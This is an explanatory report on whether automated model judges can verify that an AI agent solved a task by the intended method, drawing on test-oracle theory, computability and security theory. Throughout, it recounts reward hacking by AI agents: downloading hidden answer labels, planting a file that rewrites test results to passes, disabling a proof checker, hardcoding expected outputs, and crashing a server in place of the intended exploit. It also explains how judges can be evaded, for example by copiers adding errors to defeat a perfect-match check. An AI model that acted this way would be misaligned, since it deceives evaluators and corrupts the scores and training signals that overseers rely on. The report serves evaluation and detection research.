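# Can automated judges verify that a task was solved by the intended method?

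## What is a judge of method asked to decide?

AI systems now carry out long tasks on their own, such as repairing software or cleaning a dataset, and the people who train and rank these systems score the work automatically. The score usually depends only on the result, which a program checks by running tests or comparing the answer with a stored one. A system can therefore sometimes pass without doing the task, by finding the stored answer or interfering with the tests. For this reason, developers and evaluators often also check how the system got its result, commonly with another language model.

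### One task, two runs

Terminal-Bench 3 is a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI agents that work through a computer's command line. One task is entity resolution for a telecom company. The agent must work out which noisy billing records belong to the same customer and write the resulting groups, or clusters, to a file. Ten tests check the file's structure and the quality of the clusters.

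*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of this task that both earned the full reward of 1.00. In one, the agent built a resolution pipeline from the visible records. In the other, it found the task's public code repository, downloaded the hidden files of correct labels, and converted them into the required format. The second agent did not have to break into anything, since the labels were on the open internet. The tests ran in an isolated environment, and the submitted file had the right name, form and content.

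The Terminal-Bench team allows internet access so that agents have their full set of tools, but instructs them not to look for task-specific solutions or hints online. An agent that downloads the labels disobeys that instruction, which none of the ten tests enforces.

The *solver* is the AI system whose work is judged. The ten tests are an *outcome check*, a check of the result alone. A *method check* is a check of how the solver reached the result. Downloading the labels is a *shortcut*, a way of passing the outcome check that the task's author did not intend to count as solving the task. *Reward hacking* means using a shortcut to gain a high score or a training reward, and evaluators often call it cheating.

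The *trajectory* is the record of a solver's run, including its messages, its tool calls and the responses to them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end its trajectory by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. In the telecom task, the trajectory matters because nothing in the finished cluster file indicates where the clusters came from, and the download appears only in the trajectory.

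A *model judge* is a language model that decides whether a piece of work is acceptable. Both programs and model judges can check either the outcome of a task or the method used to solve it. For example, a short script can check the method by searching a trajectory for connections to the benchmark's repository, and a language model can check the outcome by comparing a final answer with a reference answer.

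A model judge's *view*, the part of the run that it receives, limits what it can notice. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, gives its judge the problem statement and the solver's final file. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor that reads the solver's whole sequence of reasoning and actions (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A judge with EvilGenie's view would see the cluster file but no sign of the download.

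### The question put to the judge

In the judge's question for the telecom task, Zheng and colleagues named the intended skill, entity resolution over noisy billing records, and asked whether the clusters were "inferred from the records, not copied from published labels". The question is about as precise as such a question can be, but it applies only to that task.

Most judges apply more general criteria. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), the language model GLM-5 examines a coding agent's edits one at a time. It is told to flag any edit meant to pass the tests by some means other than writing a correct, general solution. It is also given a list of known mechanisms, and it has to name the mechanism and cite the specific lines. Gabor and colleagues have their judge choose between three labels: reward hacking, heuristic solution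 and legitimate attempt. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives its reviewer models a rubric for each benchmark. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the rubric contains categories for the known risks (with examples of what to include and exclude), a category for other cheating, and a separate flag for an "unintended solution". The catch-all entries are there because nobody can list every shortcut beforehand.

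The word "purpose" in GLM-5's instructions comes close to raising the question of motive, but motive doesn't matter for measurement. NIST's *Background*, from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, focuses on whether the evaluator's intent was violated and sets aside whether the model understood, or should have understood, the task's unwritten expectations. AISI likewise uses "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent. A solver that finds the labels by accident while looking for documentation, and uses them, has still taken a shortcut. People do disagree about what a task's author intended, and some tasks are too vague to settle the disagreement.

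### Four kinds of shortcut

Shortcuts fall into four rough kinds:

- Changing the grader. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, a solver can add a nine-line file that the testing program loads automatically and that rewrites every test's result to a pass, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, demonstrate.
- Obtaining the answer. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, in an incident that Wang and colleagues recount, searched a project's version history and copied the reference fixes out of it.
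- Special-casing the test inputs. An agent in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) opens the file of test cases, reads the expected input–output pairs, and submits code that returns those outputs without computing them.
- Using a heuristic that happens to pass. Gabor and colleagues describe programs that solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed value, such as 0, for every large one, because 0 is usually right.

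Other researchers use different categories. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post by Hamin and Edelman, distinguishes solution contamination, which corresponds to obtaining the answer, from grader gaming, which covers most of the rest. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates tampering with the tests from writing code that fits only the visible ones. The four-way split is useful here because the kinds leave different traces. Clusters converted from the true labels are correct, so no further test of the file will find anything wrong with them, but a special-cased program is likely to fail on inputs its author never saw.

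The boundaries between these categories are unclear. A program that opens the test file while it runs and looks up each expected output both obtains the answers and special-cases the inputs. Gabor and colleagues count it as hardcoding. A solver can also change how the grader behaves without modifying its files. In a theorem-proving task that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent submitted a proof whose source code switched off the proof checker's verification step. The isolated grader rebuilt the project from scratch using the submitted settings and awarded 1.00 to an invalid proof.

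Heuristics are the most doubtful items on the list. Gabor and colleagues class them as misaligned behavior but not as blatant reward hacking, since a partial method may be an honest best effort at a problem the solver could not solve. Other cases are harder to excuse. One of CAISI's security tasks required the solver to exploit a particular software flaw to drive a server into an infinite loop. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. The grading program tested only for the intended effect, and the server was down.

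### Verdicts and errors

A run that passes the outcome check either used the intended method or did not, and a method check can either accept or reject it, which gives four cases.

| | Judge passes the run | Judge flags the run |
|---|---|---|
| Solver used a legitimate method | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Solver used a shortcut | False acceptance | Correct flag |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of shortcut solutions that the judge passes as legitimate. The *false rejection rate* is the share of legitimate solutions that the judge flags as shortcuts. The denominator of each rate is the total of its row in the table. Suppose 200 runs pass the tests, 20 of them by a shortcut, and the judge flags 15 of those 20 along with 9 of the 180 legitimate runs. It passes the other 5 shortcuts, so its false acceptance rate is 5/20, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 9/180, or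 5%. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge can get a false rejection rate of 0% by passing every run, or a false acceptance rate of 0% by flagging every run.

The table excludes attempts that fail the tests, because a shortcut by definition passes the outcome check. Some researchers count failed attempts anyway. AISI reports attempted cheating, and Zheng and colleagues count any attempt to use a forbidden route as a violation, whether or not it affected the reward. Error rates from such studies therefore apply to a somewhat different set of runs.

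The term "false positive" is even more confusing, because it has opposite meanings in two literatures. In work on cheat detection, a positive is a detected cheat, so a false positive is an honest run that the judge flags. Gabor and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both use the term this way. In work on answer verifiers, a positive is an accepted answer, so a false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors in training, uses this second meaning. "False negative" reverses in the same way. A reader who confuses the two meanings will mistake a low rate of one error for a low rate of the other. From here on, this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" instead, since each has only one meaning.

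Gupta and Joshi's notation helps to pin down what counts as an error in the first place. They write *r\** for the reward that the designer intends, either 0 or 1, and *r̃* for the reward that the verifier gives. The two error rates are then

ρ⁺ = P(*r̃* = 1 | *r\** = 0) and ρ⁻ = P(*r̃* = 0 | *r\** = 1).

If *r\** = 1 means "solved by a legitimate method", then ρ⁺ is the false acceptance rate and ρ⁻ the false rejection rate among runs that pass the outcome check. But Gupta and Joshi point out that *r\** usually stands for the correctness of the final answer, and that this is already a choice. Under that choice the copied clusters are a right answer, so a verifier could reward every solver that downloads them without making an error.

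### Why scores and training depend on it

A benchmark score is supposed to indicate how a system would do on tasks outside the benchmark. A score earned by copying labels from a repository indicates very little about how the system would do on a company's own billing records, which have no labels. How far this distorts a score depends on the solver and the benchmark, and the distortion can be very large. The evaluation organization METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Marking the same attempts as successes raised the estimate beyond 270 hours, past the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with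 an interval as wide as 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

Hamin and Edelman found far less cheating than METR did in CAISI's older logs, which cover models up to GPT-5. They report successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on one security benchmark and at least 4.8% on another. Much more cheating is possible than either group observed. Wang and colleagues built an automated attacker that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. Even a modest amount of cheating skews a ranking because, as NIST observes, it penalizes models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

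In training, a shortcut that earns reward becomes more common. Many developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks: the model attempts a problem several times, and the training procedure makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely in future. A widely used procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives attempt *i* in a group the weight

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

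where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Take eight attempts at the telecom task, of which seven fail and one copies the labels. The mean reward is 1/8, the copying attempt gets a weight of about +2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. An honest solution in the same position would get exactly the same +2.6. The formula contains the reward and nothing about its origin, so the procedure, as Gupta and Joshi put it, "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". Wang and colleagues add that models which learn to game evaluations can carry those strategies into settings where nobody has validated them.

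## What can a check establish, according to the theory of test oracles?

In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever determines whether a program passed when run on some input. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey covering 694 publications. The tests in the telecom task act as an oracle, and so does a model judge that reads the trajectory. In the theory of oracles, what a pass establishes depends on what the specification requires and how much of the run the oracle observes.

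### The oracle assumption

Early testing researchers mostly studied how to choose inputs, and assumed that somebody could tell whether an output was correct. Elaine Weyuker examined this "oracle assumption" in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) and concluded that it is often unrealistic. She calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if checking its output would take an extraordinary amount of time.

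That covers a lot of ordinary software. Barr and colleagues quote her remark that some programs "were written in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, an engineer simulates the airflow around a new wing because nobody knows what it will be. Other programs print too much output for anyone to check it all.

A tester without a full oracle can sometimes tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. If a program reports that the sine of an angle is 1.3, it has a bug, whatever the angle was. A check like this is a partial oracle, and it is much more informative when a program fails it than when a program passes. Judging a method is often similar. A judge that finds the downloaded labels in the telecom agent's trajectory can reject the run without knowing what a good entity-resolution pipeline looks like, but a judge that finds no download has ruled out only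 one shortcut.

Full oracles are harder to obtain for AI agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correct behavior for an agent as often "distributional rather than point-valued". The same request can produce different but equally acceptable responses, so a tester has no single expected output to compare them with.

### Programs, specifications, tests and oracles

Gourlay (1983), in *A Mathematical Framework for the Investigation of Testing*, gave testing a formal basis. His framework has a set *P* of programs, a set *S* of specifications and a set *T* of tests, together with two predicates. The predicate *corr*(*p*, *s*) holds if program *p* is correct with respect to specification *s*. The predicate *ok*(*t*, *p*, *s*) holds if test *t* judges the program correct, so it plays roughly the part of an oracle. One condition links them:

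*corr*(*p*, *s*) ⇒ *ok*(*t*, *p*, *s*) for every test *t*.

In words, the condition is that a correct program passes every test. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) point out in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* that even an oracle that passes every program on every test satisfies this condition. If the program is incorrect, as most programs are, the condition does not constrain *ok*. The framework also has only one *ok*, so nobody can use the framework to compare two oracles.

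Staats and colleagues therefore replace *ok* with a set *O* of oracles. Each oracle *o* is a predicate *o*(*t*, *p*), which holds if program *p* passes test *t*. They also add a predicate for correctness on a single test, *corr*ₜ(*t*, *p*, *s*), which holds if and only if specification *s* holds for *p* when running *t*. A correct program is correct on every test, but a faulty one may still be correct on many. For example, a sorting function that crashes on empty lists can still sort [3, 1, 2] correctly.

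The specification *s* is an ideal, the software's true requirements, and may not match any document because people write requirements down badly or incompletely. In an AI task, *s* corresponds to what the task's author intended, including whatever the author never thought to write down. The oracle *o*(*t*, *p*) doesn't take *s* as an argument, so it can only approximate *s*. Gupta and Joshi's intended reward *r\** is *corr*ₜ written as a 0 or a 1.

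### Soundness and completeness

With these predicates Staats and colleagues define two ways in which an oracle can be reliable, for a given program, specification and test:

- An oracle is *sound* if *o*(*t*, *p*) ⇒ *corr*ₜ(*t*, *p*, *s*). Whatever it passes is correct.
- An oracle is *complete* if *corr*ₜ(*t*, *p*, *s*) ⇒ *o*(*t*, *p*). Whatever is correct, it passes.

A *perfect* oracle is both sound and complete. A sound oracle has a false acceptance rate of zero, and a complete one has a false rejection rate of zero. A judge that passes even one shortcut in ten thousand is therefore unsound, and a judge that catches all twenty shortcuts in a trial may be unsound too, since it might miss the twenty-first. People usually can't verify soundness directly, because *corr*ₜ is unknown in the cases where they most want an oracle. One way around this is to plant faults, as in mutation testing,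 which Staats and colleagues treat as a requirement on the tests and the oracle together.

A model judge may also give different verdicts on the same run. Barr and colleagues allow for this by calling an oracle probabilistically sound if every run it passes with probability greater than ½ + ε is acceptable, where ε is a margin large enough for repeated sampling to settle the verdict. Repeated sampling removes random error but not consistent error. If a judge passes a certain shortcut 30% of the time, the majority verdict over many samples will almost certainly flag the run. If it passes the shortcut 70% of the time, the majority will almost certainly be wrong, and more sampling only makes the wrong verdict more stable.

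Completeness is easier to achieve than soundness. Staats and colleagues write that most oracles in research and practice aim for completeness, although they sometimes fall short. For example, an oracle that accepts only exactly 1⅓ will reject 1.3334 even where that is accurate enough for the application. Soundness is rare, usually because the oracle observes only some of the program's outputs or only part of its stored state. Staats and colleagues call the part it observes the *oracle data*, which for a model judge is the view.

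They illustrate the effect with a program that loops forever. On each pass, it outputs the value of a variable *temp*, then reads a new input and stores twice that input in *temp*. The specification requires each output to equal the previous input, with 0 as the first output, so the doubling is a fault. Inputs are whole numbers from −49 to 50. One oracle observes only the output, and another also observes *temp*. Their chances of catching the fault are as follows.

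| Tests run | Oracle observes output only | Oracle observes output and *temp* |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 possible tests of one round | 0 | 1 |
| One random test of two rounds | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

After one round, the output is still the initial 0, however wrong *temp* has become, so a tester who observes only the output cannot detect the fault with any one-round test. In two rounds, the fault reaches the output unless the first input is 0.

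Staats and colleagues also show that an oracle that observes everything another oracle observes, plus more, is at least as good at finding faults, provided both are complete, meaning that they never make false rejections. The result therefore doesn't cover model judges that sometimes make them. A judge that reads the whole trajectory has more chances to notice a shortcut, but also more chances to mistake an innocent search for one.

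An oracle's observations must also come from the run it is judging. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists this as a requirement, and Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, measured the effect of violating it in an evaluation on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated user. The benchmark's reward function compares the final database with the one that a reference solution would produce. To find the expected state, the function resets the database, replays the reference solution in it, and never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it records the agent's state before the reset. But Chen's evaluation software scored each session again after it had ended, so it read the database left by the reference solution.

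In effect, it was comparing the reference solution with itself. Out of 4,320 sessions, 4,194 passed the database check. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, only 2,883 passed, and the overall success rate dropped from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's success rate by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. Chen argues that nobody tests a benchmark's reward function because evaluators treat it as the definition of success.

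### A merge-sort exercise

All the faults so far concern results. The same definitions work for methods, and a classroom exercise is enough to show it. Students must write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers by merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the two. The grading program runs each submission on some test lists and compares the output with the correctly sorted list. Consider two specifications:

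- *s*₁: the function returns the list in ascending order.
- *s*₂: the function returns the list in ascending order, and it sorts by merge sort.

Three students submit programs, and the test list is [5, 2, 4, 2].

| Submission | Output | Meets *s*₁ | Meets *s*₂ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort | [2, 2, 4, 5] | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Insertion sort | [2, 2, 4, 5] | Yes | No | Pass |
| Merge sort that loses duplicates | [2, 4, 5] | No | No | Fail |

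The verdicts agree with *s*₁ in every row. A list of whole numbers has only one ascending arrangement, so the output matches the expected list exactly when *s*₁ holds. The verdicts would therefore agree with *s*₁ for any submission and any test list, which makes the oracle perfect for *s*₁.

For *s*₂ it is still complete, because every program that meets *s*₂ also returns the right list. But it is unsound, because it passes the insertion sort. The grading program is the same in both cases. Soundness is a relation between an oracle and a specification, so an outcome check is neither sound nor unsound until someone has specified what the task requires.

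More test lists won't help, because insertion sort returns the right answer on every list. Longer tests exposed the fault in the program with the doubled input only because the fault eventually changed an output. A stricter grading rule won't help either, because an oracle that observes only outputs receives identical data from the first two submissions and must give them the same verdict. If it passes both, it is unsound for *s*₂, and if it fails both, it is incomplete. The telecom tests would have the same limitation if an honest agent inferred every cluster correctly and another agent copied them.

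Students in real classrooms often write correct programs that use different methods. Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger (2014) collected 2,316 functionally correct solutions to three exercises and found 16 different strategies among them (*Feedback Generation for Performance Problems in Introductory Programming Assignments*).

### Oracles that observe the method

Staats and colleagues let a specification include the program's internal behavior, so *s*₂ fits their framework without any extension, but the oracle has to observe the behavior that *s*₂ restricts. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents, requiring an oracle to be sensitive to the steps or path if it is to support claims about trajectories.

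Teachers have built several oracles of this kind. *PyBryt* (Pyles, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that runs a student's program in a debugger, records the intermediate values and looks for those that the instructor marked in a reference solution. One exercise requires insertion sort. A student who calls Python's built-in `sorted` function passes the ordinary test, but PyBryt reports that the result is correct and that the intermediate values expected from insertion sort are missing.

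Gulwani and colleagues had used a related idea. Their tool matches a submission to a strategy if the values the submission computes include the strategy's key values in the same order. It assigned all 2,316 solutions correctly, after the researchers had inspected 66 of them and spent 95 minutes describing the 16 strategies. A program's text can also serve as oracle data. Taherkhani and Malmi (2013), in *Beacon- and Schema-Based Method for Recognizing Algorithms from Students' Source Code*, trained a classifier to recognize sorting algorithms, using 209 programs from textbooks and websites and 159 by students. They estimated its true positive rate at 97.0%.

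These figures are encouraging, but the exercises were introductory, and Gulwani and colleagues never needed more than seven strategies for one problem. An AI agent working for hours on a software repository has far more ways to proceed.

Even in a small exercise, someone has to decide how finely to specify the method, and the reasonable choice depends on the purpose. In one problem that Gulwani and colleagues studied, students had to test whether two strings are anagrams. Some students sorted both strings and compared them, using a handwritten bubble sort, a binary insertion sort or a library call. The researchers counted all of these as one strategy because they deserved the same feedback. In the PyBryt exercise, however, the instructor wants to catch the library call.

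A specification that is too narrow makes the oracle incomplete. If an instructor's only reference solution for finding a median begins by sorting the list, PyBryt will flag a student's solution that uses quickselect, a faster algorithm that doesn't sort the whole list. Pyles and colleagues therefore let instructors supply several reference solutions.

A method check can also be unsound, even when the oracle data includes the whole program. *Computing with CodeRunner at Coventry University* describes an assessment that awards marks for using a particular control structure, such as a loop. The Coventry grader (2019) looks for the word "for" in the submitted code, so a student can satisfy it by adding a loop that does nothing. The presence of that word is weak evidence that the student used the intended method.

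Some graders instead restrict which code students can use. The tool in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) records which classes (prewritten units of code) the reference solution uses and limits submissions to those, so students can't pass a sorting exercise by calling Java's built-in sort. This doesn't establish which algorithm the student wrote, and a handwritten insertion sort would still pass an exercise that asks for a merge sort.

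### Where model judges fit

Barr and colleagues divide the literature into four classes, according to where the oracle comes from.

| Class | Basis of the verdict | Example | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification | A condition in the code that must hold when the program reaches it | 317 |
| Derived | Other material, such as documentation, past runs or an earlier version | A comparison with the previous release | 245 |
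| Implicit | General knowledge of what is nearly always wrong | A crash detector | 76 |
| No automatic oracle | A person's judgment | A tester who reads the output | 56 |

The derived class also includes metamorphic tests, which check how the results of several runs relate to one another.

Implicit oracles do little to detect most shortcuts, because copying a file of labels doesn't crash anything. A rule that flags every change to the grader's files is close to an implicit oracle, since solvers seldom have a legitimate reason to change them. But it would wrongly flag a solver whose task is to repair the grader. Barr and colleagues note a similar exception for crashes, which are the desired result in systems built to find them.

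A model judge most resembles the human tester in the last row, because it reads a run and applies expectations that nobody has turned into a formal rule. But it is automatic, and it may also work from a document, as CAISI's reviewer models do with their rubrics, which makes it more like the derived class. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, resolve this difficulty by separating how an oracle reaches its verdict from what gives the verdict its authority. "LLM as a judge" describes only how the verdict is reached. The judge's authority may come from a specification, from criteria that a person supplies, or only from the model's own knowledge, a source that the older classification doesn't include. The model itself was the judge in 16 of the 83 studies they reviewed, while in 65 it wrote something, such as an assertion, for another mechanism to check.

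A tutoring system for quantum computing resembles the merge-sort exercise, with a model judge as its oracle. Different quantum programs can produce identical measurement statistics, so the grader in *ITAS* (2026), a language model, receives the student's code and its output, along with criteria for the approach. It is instructed to reject code that produces correct output but bypasses the concept being taught. The judge therefore has a method specification and the relevant evidence, both of which *s*₂ requires of any oracle. Its verdicts can still be wrong, because a model can misread the code it receives. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* accordingly treats a model judge as an instrument that needs validation, and considers its assessments better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

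An oracle also does not have to answer every question, and Barr and colleagues' formal definition allows it to be undefined for some runs. *AuditKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for evaluating language models and agents, puts this into practice by letting its oracles return "unknown" as well as success or failure. It runs a scorer only if the evidence the scorer needs was observed, and otherwise its report lists the missing evidence. A judge that receives only the cluster file from the telecom task would be right to return "unknown" when asked about the method.

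## Can the method be inferred from the result or from one recorded run?

No judge, however capable, can tell two runs apart if it sees the same information about both. Giving the judge more information often helps, but no general procedure can answer some questions about programs, and other questions are about what the solver would have done in a run that never happened.

### Identical views

Let *V*(τ) be the view that a judge receives of a run τ. A language model can give different verdicts on the same input, so let *q*(*v*) be the probability that the judge flags a run when it receives the view *v*. Now take an honest run τ₀ and a shortcut run τ₁ with the same view, so that *V*(τ₀) = *V*(τ₁). Then

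P(judge flags τ₁) = *q*(*V*(τ₁)) = *q*(*V*(τ₀)) = P(judge flags τ₀).

That is the whole proof. The judge's size, training and instructions determine *q*, and the equation holds for every *q*.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) states the argument in terms of judges that receive only a customer's request and an agent's final reply. In an experiment with planted faults, one such judge gave the same verdict to both members of all 151 pairs of this kind. The proof does not depend on what the judge receives, so it also applies to a judge that receives a cluster file, a software patch or a whole trajectory.

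Suppose that every shortcut run is paired with an honest run that looks identical to the judge, and that the judge flags 30% of the shortcut runs. It will then also flag 30% of the honest runs, apart from random variation. Its false acceptance rate is 70% and its false rejection rate is 30%. These add up to 100%, as they would if the judge flagged runs at random. Background knowledge doesn't change this. If nine in ten agents that pass a task cheat, flagging every run is the best guess, but it means flagging every honest run too.

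On many tasks, exact twins are rare. An honest entity-resolution pipeline will seldom reproduce the hidden labels perfectly, whereas a direct conversion of the labels will. A more general bound covers such cases. Let *D* be the total variation distance between the views of shortcut runs and those of honest runs. This is the largest gap, over all possible sets of views, between the probability that a shortcut run's view falls in the set and the probability that an honest run's view does. No judge's flag rates on the two groups can differ by more than *D*, so

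false acceptance rate + false rejection rate ≥ 1 − *D*.

Suppose copied files always match the labels perfectly and 5% of honest files do. Then *D* is 0.95, and a judge that has the labels can catch every copier by flagging all perfect files, while wrongly flagging only 5% of honest agents. A suspiciously good result can therefore be evidence about the method. But a copier can defeat this check by adding a few errors to the file, and if a task has only one correct answer, as in sorting a list of whole numbers, a correct result provides no such evidence.

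Mohammadi notes that the argument doesn't cover judges with tools, retrieval or access to the environment's state. Such a judge can fetch more evidence, which in effect enlarges its view. But two different methods can still produce the same complete trajectory. One solver may recall a published answer from its training data while another works out the answer without writing down any steps, and both may send identical messages and make identical tool calls.

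### What no checker can decide about every program

When the judge can see a program that the solver wrote, it can try to infer the method from the code, but computability theory sets a different kind of limit here. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property for every program. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program returns for each input, including whether it returns at all. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, sorting every list correctly is a non-trivial semantic property. The Coventry grader checks a non-semantic property, whether the code contains the word "for", which a text search can decide.

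The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program *a* and input *i*, whether *a* stops when run on *i*. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it sorts every list. For any *a* and *i*, we can write a program *t* that takes a list, runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then sorts the list by merge sort. *t* sorts every list if *a* stops on *i*, and otherwise never returns anything. The checker's output on *t* would therefore show whether *a* stops on *i*, so no algorithm can be such a checker.

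It is also undecidable whether two programs compute the same function, because *t* computes the same function as an ordinary merge sort exactly when *a* stops on *i*. Yanofsky notes this result in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, a paper on when two programs count as the same algorithm.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to *s*₂, the specification that requires merge sort, because insertion sort computes the same function but violates *s*₂. The construction still works, though, because *t* sorts by merge sort only if *a* stops. In a case closer to cheating, *t* runs *a* on *i* and then opens an answer file. An algorithm that could decide, for every program, whether it would ever open that file would also solve the halting problem. A model judge is a computation, so these results apply to it however large it is.

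These limits apply to a checker that must be right about every possible program, but particular programs are often easy to check. Anyone who knows merge sort can verify a ten-line version of it, and a program that consists of a table of test inputs and expected outputs is easy to recognize. A checker can also avoid the problem by accepting errors in one direction. For example, it could flag every program with any instruction that might open a file, though this would also flag some programs that never reach the instruction. Or it could return "unknown" for the hard cases.

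A recorded run is easier still to check, because it is a finite list of events. A judge can go through the list to see whether the solver opened the answer file. Time limits also make outcome checks decidable. If a benchmark stops each program after ten minutes, anyone can find out whether a program returns the right output on 100 given inputs by running it. Rice's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect any particular error rate on the programs that solvers actually write.

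### When two programs use the same method

A judge with unlimited computing power would still need to know what counts as the same method. Yanofsky places algorithms between programs and functions. Many programs implement quicksort, and quicksort is one of many algorithms that compute the function that sorts a list. Yanofsky defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same, but concedes that whether two programs belong together "is really a subjective decision". The later *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) describes this first answer as tentative and considers several ways of grouping programs.

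The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that holds between two programs whenever they express the same algorithm. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no single such relation can be right. An equivalence relation has to be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C.

Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, it gets the remainders 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version was closer to repeated subtraction, which goes from (48, 18) to (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6). It is slower, but it only requires subtraction, so a child who can't yet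 divide can carry it out. Most mathematicians would call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

Another variant, also named after Euclid, replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, so this variant reaches the answer without computing 12.

Blass and colleagues think that whether two programs count as the same algorithm varies more with purpose than with personal opinion. Suppose one program's output is the input of another. A programmer can store the whole intermediate text, which is fast but uses memory, or recompute each character whenever the second program needs it, which is slow but uses very little memory. On a device with little memory these are different algorithms, but elsewhere the difference may be an implementation detail.

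Fixing the person and the purpose isn't enough to define when two algorithms are the same either. Blass, the paper's first author, sorts exams alphabetically by dividing the pile into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and merging the stacks in pairs. This is merge sort if each stack holds one exam, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. A slight change in stack size seems like a matter of convenience, but enough slight changes turn one algorithm into the other. If every neighboring pair in the chain counts as the same but the two ends don't, then sameness is not transitive, so it isn't an equivalence relation. Quicksort is similar in practice, because programmers often leave small portions unsorted and finish with a pass of insertion sort.

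Blass and colleagues consider only deterministic programs that do a bounded amount of work per step and don't interact with anything, and they expect the situation to be worse for other kinds of programs. AI agents are another kind, because they sample their actions at random and constantly interact with their environment.

The paper isn't about grading, and a grader needs less than Shore asked for. A grader only has to set a boundary around the acceptable methods for one task, not divide all programs into algorithms. The instructor in the merge-sort exercise could allow insertion sort on stacks of up to eight items. The limit of eight is arbitrary, and without such a rule two careful judges might disagree about a student who used stacks of twenty. They would still agree that plain insertion sort isn't merge sort, and that the agent that downloaded the telecom labels didn't do entity resolution.

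Whether two programs differ also depends on how finely one describes their steps. In another example from the paper, one program goes down a decision tree and looks up six yes-or-no values on the way, while a second looks up all 63 values in the tree before it picks an answer. If the description treats the whole lookup as one step, the two programs pass through exactly the same states. Blass and colleagues argue that anyone who cares about the difference should add variables to the state that record which values the program used. Likewise, if a trajectory records the running of a script as a single step, a script that uses the intended method and one that cheats can leave the same record.

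### Access and influence

Showing that the solver never opened the answer file (a claim about access) requires different evidence from showing that its answer did not depend on the file (a claim about influence). Both claims can be true of the same run, and computer security has a theory of the difference between them.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of its possible traces, where a trace is a sequence of states. A *trace property* is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's traces are in that set. One example in the paper is a policy that forbids a system from writing to the network after reading from a file. A single trace with a file read and a later network write is enough to show a violation, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it.

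The rule against opening the answer file has the same form. The permitted traces are

{*t* : there is no *i* for which *t*[*i*] opens the answer file}.

A judge can therefore check the rule using one record, as long as the record is complete. If the logging software misses some file accesses, the absence of an entry is only weak evidence that a file was not accessed.

Influence needs a different definition. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined *noninterference* for systems shared by users with high and low security clearances. High users' commands must not affect what low users observe, so deleting all of those commands would leave the low users' observations unchanged. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes noninterference as the requirement that no action in one security domain can influence later outputs in another.

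Clarkson and Schneider point out that this is not a trace property, because whether a trace is acceptable depends on whether the system also has another trace with the high commands removed and the same low observations. They call a policy on whole sets of traces a *hyperproperty*. It applies to the system as a whole, so a single run can't satisfy or violate it.

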